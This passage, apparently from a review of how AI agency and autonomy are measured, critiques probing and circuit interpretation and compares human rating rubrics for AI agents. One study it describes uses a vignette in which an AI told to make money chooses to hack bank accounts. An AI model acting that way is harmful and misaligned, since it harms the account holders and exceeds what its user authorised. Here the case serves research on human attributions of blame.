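Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate or fuzzy picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If they are right, the agent that went up was trying to reach the goal but was mistaken about where it was, and judging it by its moves alone would underestimate how goal-directed it is.

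### Whether the agent believed the map

The conclusion depends on the decoded map matching how the agent represents the grid. But the team trained the probe to reproduce the true grid, because there is no record of what the agent believes. When the decoded map differs from the true grid, the agent may have represented the goal in the wrong place, or the probe may have misread an accurate representation.

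The open rooms show that the probe makes errors. The agent never made a wrong move there, yet 5.4% of its moves were wrong when judged against the decoded map. If the agent believed the decoded map, it would have acted against its belief in each of these cases and happened to choose correctly. It is much more likely that the agent had the right information and the probe misread it.

Errors of this kind can also make a wrong move look right by chance. In the example, suppose the agent correctly represents the goal's location but moves up for some other reason, and the probe misplaces the goal by one square in a random direction. One time in four, the probe will place the goal one square too high, and the move will look like the result of a false belief. Such coincidences are probably more likely where walls are sparse, because an open grid often has two best moves and a maze has only one.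 Some of the fall from 88.4% to 37.4% in the table may therefore reflect the number of moves that count as right rather than a change in the agent.

The study gives no chance baseline for the 57.9%. One way to estimate it is to move the goal from its true position in random directions, by as much as the probe typically misplaces it, and count how many of the agent's wrong moves would then be right. Only the amount by which 57.9% exceeds this baseline would be evidence of false beliefs.

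A direct comparison of the two maps also counts against the false-belief explanation. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9% of the agent's moves were right on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the true grid fit its behaviour better. As the reverse of the 57.9% figure, the paper also reports what share of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid. From these figures we can estimate how every 100 moves divide up.

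| Out of 100 moves | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right on both maps | 88.7 | 65.6 |
| Right only on the true grid | 8.6 | 13.1 |
| Right only on the decoded map | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| Wrong on both maps | 1.4 | 8.5 |

If the decoded map accurately recorded the agent's beliefs, it should predict the agent's moves better than the other map wherever the two imply different moves. It does far worse on the smallest grids and equally well on the largest. Some of the 12.8 moves on the largest grids may well reflect real false beliefs, since a noisy reading of a false belief would sometimes match the agent's behaviour and sometimes not, but we can't tell how many from these numbers.

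Arghal and colleagues attribute the poor match partly to their decision to keep only one position for the agent and one for the goal, which ignores other probable positions. When they considered the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the true grid did. They infer that the agent acts on a range of possible positions. This is plausible, but considering more positions also gives any move more chances to count as right. For a fair comparison, the true grid would need the same allowance, for example by counting moves that suit a goal on a neighbouring square.

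An agent with accurate beliefs and the right goal can still make mistakes because, as Arghal and colleagues mention in a lay summary, it may be unable to work out the right sequence of actions. This is a likely problem in the mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes and the decoded map accounted for the smallest share of them. The team had set the model's reasoning effort to low because otherwise it didn't finish reasoning about the large, dense grids. So even the mistakes that the decoded map can't account for are not evidence that the agent lacks the goal.

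### Interventions on the agent

When researchers changed the arrows on the Sokoban network's decoded map, the agent changed its route. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test using pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was right on both grids in a pair, and they used only pairs where the model chose correctly on both. They then copied the model's activity on one grid into its run on the other to see if it would switch to the first grid's move.

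Copying the activity of a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all layers at once always changed it. In control pairs, where the same move was correct, the copying left the move unchanged in all 144 attempts.

Copying the activity in all layers worked only at the text of the grid and at the token just before the answer, so its success is weak evidence about beliefs. Copying all the activity at the grid text is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. By the token just before the answer, the model has finished reasoning, and the activity may contain little more than the chosen move. Copying didn't work at the tokens before the reasoning, from which the team had decoded the map. This makes sense if the model uses the grid text again as it reasons, since a language model can draw on every earlier part of its text. In that case, the map may be a by-product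 that the agent doesn't use.

Arghal and colleagues take the more charitable view that the information is spread over several layers, so changing one is not enough. Their evidence fits this too, but they call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal link as an open problem. A better test would add or remove only the part of the activity that the probe decodes as the goal's position, across several layers, and check whether the agent heads for the new position.

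### How the probe affects the result

The result also depends on the kind of probe. The study reports 39.1% accuracy for a linear probe in the same setting where the non-linear one reached about 70%, and the team infers that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The design of the linear probe offers a simpler explanation. For a square with coordinates *x* and *y*, the probe decides between "goal" and "open" by the sign of

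score(goal) − score(open) = **w** · **h** + *ax* + *by* + *c*,

where **h** is the model's activity and **w**, *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed in training. One step to the right always adds *a*, whatever the activity is. On any three squares in a row, the value for the middle square must therefore be the average of the values for its neighbours. If the probe correctly prefers "open" for both neighbours, both values are negative, so it must prefer "open" for the middle square as well.

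This linear probe therefore cannot correctly mark a goal that lies between two open squares, however simply the model encodes the goal's position. A separate linear probe for each square would not have this limitation. The team also trained probes to read the distance to the goal, which is a single number and doesn't require coordinates. The linear probe did this almost as well as the non-linear one, with an average error before the reasoning of 3.4 steps compared with 3.2. The 39% figure applies to one kind of probe, and a rater who had tried only that kind might have concluded that the agent had no usable picture of the grid.

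A powerful probe creates the opposite problem, because it may do work that the researcher then attributes to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that read a word's part of speech from its representation. For comparison, they made up a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that it keeps in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by memorising the tag for each word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

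selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one learns the nonsense task almost as well, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Which layer appears to represent parts of speech better therefore depends on whether a researcher ranks them by accuracy or by selectivity.

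The probe that decoded the grid agent's map is about as large as the least selective one in the table. The tasks are different, so its size doesn't show that it is unselective, but the study reports no control task for the map. A control would be useful because the probe is given the coordinates of each square and can learn what is usually there. For example, the sample grids have walls all round the edge, so on an 11-by-11 grid a probe could get 40 of the 121 squares right without using the model's activity.

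A suitable control already exists for a similar problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly if they were copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurred. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. For the grid agent, researchers could shuffle each square's labels across grids. A control probe could then learn only what usually stands on that square, and any extra accuracy of the real probe would have to come from the model's activity.

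Control tasks have problems too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its result on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, though a different test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due only to the probe. Random tags are assigned by word, and a good representation makes the word easy to identify, so it also helps with the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is suitably cautious in treating low selectivity as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe has exploited, rather than as proof that the property is missing.

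### Several explanations of the same network

Even if a better probe passed every control, its map might be only one of several good accounts of the same activity. The activity might contain only a rough direction and distance to the goal, which a probe with 1,024 hidden units might convert into squares. This would also explain why the decoded goal is blurred and the walls are poorly marked. Which account is correct may not matter for predicting the agent's next move, but it affects how much of a world model the agent has, since a rough direction and distance would be much less of one than a map of the grid.

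Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how common such rival accounts are, using networks small enough that they could check a vast number of accounts. One network had learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then output 1 if either check succeeds. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

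Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a part of the network that can produce the behaviour on its own, and then working out what each component of the circuit computes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one network that each computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations each, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network whose activity responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm required. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total. Interventions are a stricter test than probes, but here they didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation.

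XOR is unusually easy for an explanation to fit, because it has only four combinations of inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, but larger networks had more explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers acknowledge that language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

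Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a milder version of the problem in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The team used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits from five models, running it separately on common and rare words. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but this is weak evidence that the models handle the two kinds of word differently, because circuits found with one kind also worked on the other. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of the performance. Even repeated runs on the same kind of word gave different circuits.

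Two inspectors could therefore find the same computation in a model and still report different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to use two separate rules, which the tests distinguished. A circuit's apparent accuracy also depended on how strictly they tested it. It rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections that the method had selected.

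Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply to these findings, which is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. That seems right for many engineering purposes. It helps less with scoring agency, because one acceptable explanation may include a representation of the goal and another may not. A rater who finds the first has to look for the second before crediting the agent with that representation.

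### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

Even a perfect map would show only what the agent takes to be true. To explain a move, we also need to know what the agent is trying to bring about. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes this distinction central to a research programme. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as "the goal is in row 4". Believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one, though both involve the same proposition. Chalmers calls the attempt to read such attitudes from a system's internal workings propositional interpretability.

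Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of an AI system's most important attitudes. For the agent that went up, an entry might record the goal of reaching the goal square, a judgement with 60% confidence that it is in row 4, and the action of moving up. The word "belief" suggests a mind, but Chalmers allows more general attitudes that don't require one. Even a thermostat has these attitudes, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another. The attitudes don't have to be sentences either, so a map in a mouse's brain can count. The decoded map of the grid could therefore go in a thought log.

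Chalmers distinguishes two conditions that theories of mental content use to determine what an internal state represents. On the information condition, a state represents cats if it is active when cats are present, and on the use condition, it represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Many recent theories appeal to both. Probes test for information and interventions test for use, so the map from the grid agent has some support on the first condition and very little on the second. Chalmers discusses a case with stronger evidence, a network that learned the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read the positions of the pieces, then altered the network's activity to turn a black piece into a white one, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

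He also doubts that probing extends easily from beliefs to goals, because training a probe requires the right answers, and researchers have them for the state of a board or a grid but not for a system's goals. This limit clearly applies to the grid study. Its probes located the square marked "G", which an agent would need to represent whether it wanted to reach that square or avoid it, and none of them tested for a goal in his sense. The team assumed that the agent wanted to reach the square, because it had been instructed to and its behaviour fitted.

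*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a more basic objection. If a system's beliefs and desires are whichever ones best make sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets may do so equally well. There would then be no single correct thought log, and the contents of any log would depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract draws on the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who argued that evidence may not settle what a person means or believes. It concludes that we should either give up the idea that the best interpretation fixes attitudes or find stricter constraints on what counts as the best.

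The 57.9% figure shows how the choice of what to keep fixed can matter. Arghal and colleagues kept the goal fixed and let the agent's beliefs vary, so they could attribute a wrong move to a false belief but never to another goal. An interpreter who assumed that the agent's beliefs matched the true grid would have to explain the same move by another goal or a slip. This choice is much like choosing which goal to test when scoring the mouse from its behaviour, and looking inside the agent has not removed the need to make it.

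More evidence can still rule out some interpretations. An agent that detours to collect a useless key may want the key for its own sake, or it may wrongly believe that it needs the key to reach the goal. If the instructions stated that no door exists and the key does nothing, an agent with the false belief should stop collecting it, while an agent that wants keys should continue. A probe for whether the agent represents the key as necessary would also help, provided that changing this representation changed the route.

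## Human raters scoring agents from code and from behaviour

Only one team scored the grid agent, so we can't tell how closely another team would have agreed. Researchers usually measure agreement by having several people score the same systems separately and comparing the results. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, where three researchers rated the autonomy of ten applications that run on language models by reading their source code, without running them.

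All ten applications use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building scaffolds in which language models exchange messages, use tools and sometimes run code. Cihon and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out decisions without human oversight, which is only part of what Dung means by the term. Their rubric has five attributes, each with three levels. The first two concern the impact a system can have, and the other three concern how people oversee it.

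| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Sealed off from the computer it runs on | Access to the internet and to that computer |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible, but with a limit on the number of exchanges | No limit |
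| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Composio, one of the ten, is a platform for building agents. To rate its actions, a rater looks for the setting that controls whether agents can run code. Composio's agents can, so it scores "higher". To rate its environment, the rater checks whether that code runs inside a Docker container, which isolates it to protect the rest of the computer. AutoGen uses a container by default, but Composio's developers overrode this, so it scores "higher" again. Composio also scores "higher" on human in the loop. It scores "lower" on orchestration because its agents interact in a fixed order, and "lower" on observability because a system that shows users what it is doing counts as less autonomous.

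### Agreement beyond chance

Raters who guessed would still agree some of the time, so the percentage of matching scores overstates how well a rubric works. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that Cohen's original version compares two raters and that Fleiss extended the idea to several. Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

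κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed agreement, averaged over all the applications. The agreement on one application is the share of pairs of raters who chose the same level, so it is 1 if all three scores match, 1/3 if only two match, and 0 if all three differ. P_e is the agreement expected by chance. We calculate it by squaring each level's share of all the scores and adding the squares.

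Suppose the raters use the three levels equally often, so that chance agreement is P_e = 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33. If 76% of pairs agree, kappa is (0.76 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.64, meaning the raters achieved 64% of the possible agreement beyond chance. The 76% is invented for the example, but 0.64 is the overall kappa that Cihon and colleagues report. By a common convention, anything above 0.60 counts as substantial agreement. Taken separately, only orchestration and human in the loop scored above 0.60.

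| Attribute | Kappa | Applications at lower / middle / higher | Estimated chance agreement | Estimated observed agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 2 / 5 / 3 | 38% | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | 2 / 1 / 7 | 54% | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 1 / 2 / 7 | 54% | 82% |
| Observability | 0.47 | 5 / 5 / 0 | 50% | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 0 / 2 / 8 | 68% | 78% |

The last two columns are estimates from the published kappas and the consensus scores the raters later agreed on. They assume that the individual scores had the same spread as the consensus scores. For actions, the consensus was "higher" for eight applications and "middle" for two, so raters scoring at random in those proportions would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A kappa of 0.30 then corresponds to observed agreement of 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 78%.

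If this estimate is roughly right, the raters agreed about actions almost as often as about orchestration, and they disagreed most about observability. Kappa is low for actions largely because most of the applications were alike. The low value is still a reason for caution, because agreement on eight similar cases doesn't show that raters can tell the levels apart. The observed agreement would be lower than the estimate if the individual scores were more spread out than the consensus scores.

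The overall value of 0.64 is higher than the average of the five separate values, 0.54. When all the scores are pooled, raters get credit for knowing that these applications generally score higher on actions than on observability. The separate values better show whether raters can distinguish one application from another.

The sample of ten applications is also very small. If one rater changed one score for actions so that a two-to-one split became unanimous, kappa would rise by about 0.2. *Beyond Training* (2026), in which two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI, reports that its kappa is similarly fragile. One more matching score would have raised it from 0.74 to 0.87.

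### What the code left open

The raters could all read the same settings, but they still had to decide what the settings meant for autonomy. For actions, AutoGen's own setting doesn't always show what an agent can do, because an application's developers may have added their own tools or a second framework. For observability, a log may be useful to developers without informing the application's users. An agent in a container that looks sealed may still reach other systems by calling outside services.

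"Human in the loop" had one of the higher kappas, but Cihon and colleagues found it hard to define as well. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. The answer may depend on the kind of action the human is approving.

Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, show how this can affect even an agreed score. In both, according to Cihon and colleagues, one sub-agent involves a human, but the sub-agents that carry out the work do not. Their scoring guide puts mixed arrangements at the middle level, yet the consensus scores are "higher" for Dream Team and "lower" for GraphRAG. The raters may have considered whether the human supplied the main input or was only a fallback, but the guide has no rule for that. A new rater who followed the guide literally would disagree with both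 published scores.

Clearer rules could fix problems like these, but some facts about autonomy aren't in the code. Cihon and colleagues list behaviour that emerges only in complex environments, adjustments an agent makes in response to its user, and the effects of its actions on later conditions. They also didn't score how specific the agent's goals are, because that depends partly on the language model. An application would therefore keep its score if its developers replaced an old model with a much stronger one.

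The scores describe what a scaffold permits, but an agent allowed to run any code may never do anything risky. Cihon and colleagues leave the comparison with tests of running systems to future work, so their study doesn't show whether the two methods agree about these ten applications.

### A behavioural scale

Samuel Presgraves, an independent researcher, has proposed a scale meant to be used without access to a system's code. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores systems on seven dimensions, each with the same six levels. The dimensions cover how far a system processes information without being prompted, keeps its memory and identity over time, responds to and acts on its surroundings (environmental agency), starts social contact, produces creative work unasked, models its own abilities and state, and forms its own goals.

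| Level | Name | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Dormant | Nothing without direct input |
| 1 | Responsive | Reacts to explicit triggers only |
| 2 | Conditioned | Follows preset rules or schedules |
| 3 | Contextual | Adapts to its surroundings within limits |
| 4 | Self-directed | Starts acting from its internal state and sets its own sub-goals |
| 5 | Sovereign | Sets and revises its own goals |

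A rater scores each dimension twice. The active score covers periods when a user has started a task or conversation, and the ambient score covers periods when nobody is using the system. Presgraves averages the active and ambient scores separately, because an agent may work independently for an hour and then do nothing until the next request.

| System | Type | Active average | Idle (ambient) average |
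| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airi | Companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes | Task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | Task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | Task agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | Consumer assistant | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | Consumer assistant | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The three task agents did well during tasks, but Presgraves attributes all their idle activity to schedules. Claude Code, for example, can run jobs at set times, and Hermes has a nightly self-improvement cycle. Airi was the only system to score 4 on any dimension while idle. It has moods that change over time, contacts its user unprompted and publishes creative work. No system scored 5 on anything.

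Presgraves did all the scoring and also developed Airi, and he acknowledges both as limitations. His scores for Airi come from about eleven months of interaction with it. The rubric calls for scoring based on behaviour, but for the other five products he relied largely on company documents and published system prompts, with some direct observation.

The task agents each score 4 on environmental agency during tasks because they handle files, run code and direct sub-agents. But the published test for level 4 requires a system to monitor its environment and act on it without task prompts, and these agents were working on tasks that users had given them. A stricter rater could therefore give them 3, the level for choosing tools to suit a task.

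### Self-direction and timers

Airi's high idle scores depend on Presgraves's Idle-Gap Test. To earn a 4 while idle, a system must act without a user prompt, a scheduled trigger or an event in its environment, and the activity must come from its internal state. A system that produces nothing without these triggers scores at most 3.

Airi, however, has a timer that wakes it periodically. Presgraves does not count this as a trigger, because he distinguishes between timers as rules and timers as a substrate. A timer that posts a quote every hour is a rule, since anyone who knows the rule can predict the result. A timer is a substrate if it only gives the program a chance to run, and what the program does then depends on its internal state.

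The distinction has a reasonable purpose, since every program needs something to make the processor run it, and it would be odd to deny a system self-direction for that reason alone. But a rater can't apply the distinction just by watching. Suppose Airi messages its user at 3 a.m. about an old conversation. A changing internal state may have prompted the message, or Airi may have been following an instruction to pick an old conversation at random every night and write about it. The observer couldn't predict the message in either case.

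To tell these cases apart, a rater would have to read the scaffold code, or change the stored state and see whether the messages changed as expected. Raters cannot apply the test that separates Airi from the other products without access to a system's architecture or source code, although Presgraves says the rubric requires neither.

The line is hard to draw even for someone who knows the design. Presgraves gives Hermes a 2 for its nightly work because a clock starts it. But what Hermes does each night presumably also depends on what it has stored, so a rater could argue for Hermes much as Presgraves does for Airi.

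Presgraves accepts that a rater who rejects the distinction would cap the affected scores at 2, but he does not give the resulting average. In his table, Airi while idle scores 4 on six dimensions and 3 on one, an average of (6 × 4 + 3)/7 = 3.86. In the worst case, all six 4s would fall to 2, and the average would be (6 × 2 + 3)/7 = 2.14. Airi would still come first, but its lead over Hermes would shrink from 2.00 to 0.29. The fall would be smaller if some of the six scores do not depend on the distinction, which is possible.

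### Agreement about behaviour

Presgraves says nobody yet knows how well independent raters would agree on his scale. The closest figures from 2026 are for related judgements. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two researchers separately used a five-level scale to rate how much each of 20 people had delegated to an AI system during a work session. They chose the same level for only half the people but were never more than one level apart.

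The kappa for those judgements was 0.65, almost the same as the overall value in the AutoGen study, but the two are not comparable. The delegation study used a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference between the raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Half the pairs differed by one level and the rest matched, so the average squared difference was 0.5. A kappa of 0.65 implies that the average expected by chance was about 1.43, since 1 − 0.5/1.43 = 0.65. The choice of weighting can change kappa considerably. *Beyond Training* gives three kappas for the same ratings: 0.53 without weighting, 0.63 when the penalty grows in proportion to the difference, and 0.74 when it grows with the square of the difference.

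Narrower questions can produce better agreement. When the researchers in the delegation study classified a person's strategy in each of four phases of work, they agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises against rubric terms such as "high quality", which leave the standard to the rater, and recommends listing observations that raters can compare.

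Raters can still disagree when they share a rubric. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same rubric to decide which of an agent's 56 actions called for an intervention. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, but no action was flagged by all three. The kappas for the three pairs were 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18. A negative kappa means the pair agreed less often than expected by chance.

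The highest figure, 0.94, comes from *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), in which two researchers sorted developers' written answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI. The answers were already about autonomy, so the researchers didn't have to infer it from a record of actions. None of these studies scored the agency of a system. A better test would have several raters score the same agents, some from only the code and others from only a record of behaviour, and compare agreement within each group with agreement between the two groups.

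### Profiles that need several kinds of evidence

Some rubrics are hard to classify as based on either code or behaviour. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and illustrates the method with four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
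| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The autonomy levels describe how a system shares work with its principal, the person or group in control of it. At level 2, the principal has to stay engaged and be ready to take over. At level 4, the system can do everything by itself in certain circumstances. A rater would need to know what the system can do alone and which permissions and operating rules apply to it.

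The efficacy score combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated by people or physical. A rater can often work this out from the system's design. AlphaGo, for example, can affect nothing beyond the Go board. But to score generality, a rater has to see how well the system performs on many kinds of task. Goal complexity is the hardest to classify as something to judge from design or from behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest judging it partly by how long a task would take a person, which is behavioural evidence. But their levels also refer to breaking a goal into sub-goals, which a system may do without any outward sign.

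Raters could dispute some of the example scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, the level for systems that can break a complex goal into sub-goals. But they also say it lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are complex enough. Another rater might give it a 2, the same score as AlphaGo.

Scores also differ between rubrics. Dung gives a bare language model zero for efficacy because it only produces text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 because its text can influence people who then act. The facts are the same in both cases, and the rubrics differ only in whether they count effects through other people. Raters using the same rubric could therefore agree perfectly, and the system's score would still differ from one rubric to the other.

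*Defining AI Agents* (2026) objects that most evaluations of autonomy, including this taxonomy, test capability when they should measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user. The point comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this account, a very capable agent would have little autonomy if its developer made it ask for approval at every step.

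Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly anticipate the objection. Their levels mention the principal's role, and they say the same model can have very different profiles with different tools and environments. One system may also need separate scores for different tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026) includes ratings of how autonomously AI performed 11 kinds of development work, and it warns that autonomy in a narrow subtask doesn't imply the same autonomy across the whole category.

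### One product in different hands

If autonomy depends on the user's role, the same software can be more autonomous with one user than with another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives evidence of this from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which asks the user to approve each action by default but lets them switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

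A rater who applied the AutoGen rubric to the default settings would probably conclude that Claude Code always consults its user, which would be wrong for many sessions with experienced users. Those users still supervised Claude Code, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks people move from checking every action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

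The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. The company concludes that the model, the user and the product all help to determine autonomy, so it is not a fixed property of a model or system.

Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6. Presgraves, however, uses a scheduled reminder system as an example of level 2 out of 5. Both ratings make sense, but a reader who saw only the word "autonomy" and a number would miss that they measure different things. Anthropic was measuring whether an agent works without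 human direction, while Presgraves is interested in whether the activity comes from the system itself or from a rule that somebody set.

Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, and Anthropic considers the results useful mainly for comparing actions. Manual checks of a related judgement showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Rating everything twice with the same model might not expose such an error, because the model could repeat it.

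### Who sees intention in a machine

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classic animation by Heider and Simmel in which simple shapes move around a screen. Viewers saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. People evidently see intention in very little behaviour, so a rater's impression that a system has intentions is weak evidence that it has them.

People also differ in how readily they attribute human qualities to machines. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reviews research in which lonely people were more likely to do so, as were children and younger adults compared with older adults. Some studies also found differences between countries. People are more inclined to attribute a mind to a robot when they need to explain or predict what it will do, as raters do.

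People's beliefs about a machine affect how they interpret it. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), participants were less likely to treat an ironic remark as deliberate when it came from an AI companion than from a person, and more likely to take the AI's remark for a mistake about the context. Their brain responses to the AI's irony were also weaker, and varied with how sincere and trustworthy they thought the AI was.

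Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured a related kind of judgement. In their first study, 50 people read a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system decides to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 on average (standard deviation 31) and its causal role at 80 (standard deviation 24). They all read the same story, so different evidence can't explain the spread, although some of it may come from people using the scale differently.

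A second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 62 when the user told it to hack the banks, 80 when it chose the hacking but not the goal of making money, and 78 when it chose both. The difference between the last two was not significant. The AI's choice of means affected the ratings, but its choice of goal, which separates the top levels of many rubrics, hardly did. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had performed the same action.

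These participants were members of the public without training or a detailed rubric, so trained raters might differ less. But training may not be enough when the rater has a personal stake in the system. Presgraves warns about the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute understanding or intention to simple programs, and says he can't rule it out in his own assessment of Airi. He recommends using raters who don't know which system they are judging.

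### Agency as a social relation

The social scientists Timaite and Castelle draw a stronger conclusion from such differences in *Agents without Agency* (2025). They argue that agency is not a property of an individual system but something people attribute to one another in social situations, which involves deciding who can be held to account. On this view, whether something is an agent can change with the observer and the setting. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency is not a quantity that can be measured, and a study in which chatbots seemed like agents to some users but not to others.

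On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems are gaining agency, and a set of scores like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rests on a mistake. Timaite and Castelle criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for adopting definitions from AI research without questioning them. They examine six such definitions from the 1990s and find that five treat agency purely as an individual property and leave out accountability. They follow the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who propose studying when people start to treat AI systems as agents, rather than asking what agency really is.

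Anthropic's findings support part of this argument, since they show that Claude Code's autonomy depends on its relationship with a user. But researchers can measure relationships too, for example by counting how often users interrupt an agent. The human-in-the-loop attribute in the AutoGen study also describes a relationship.

Observers can disagree about a question that has a right answer. People who watched the two-step task might disagree about whether the reward-as-cue learner was planning, but the learner would still have no representation of where the doors led. Timaite and Castelle's own account of agency includes flexibility, which covers the ability to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. These abilities may belong to a group of people and machines rather than to one system, but researchers could still test for them.

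The objection is more convincing about accountability. Nobody could learn from Composio's code who should answer for harm its agents cause. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have an incentive to present their systems as agents because this can shift blame away from the systems' makers. For a similar reason, Johnson and Miller objected to levels of abstraction that hide a system's designers.

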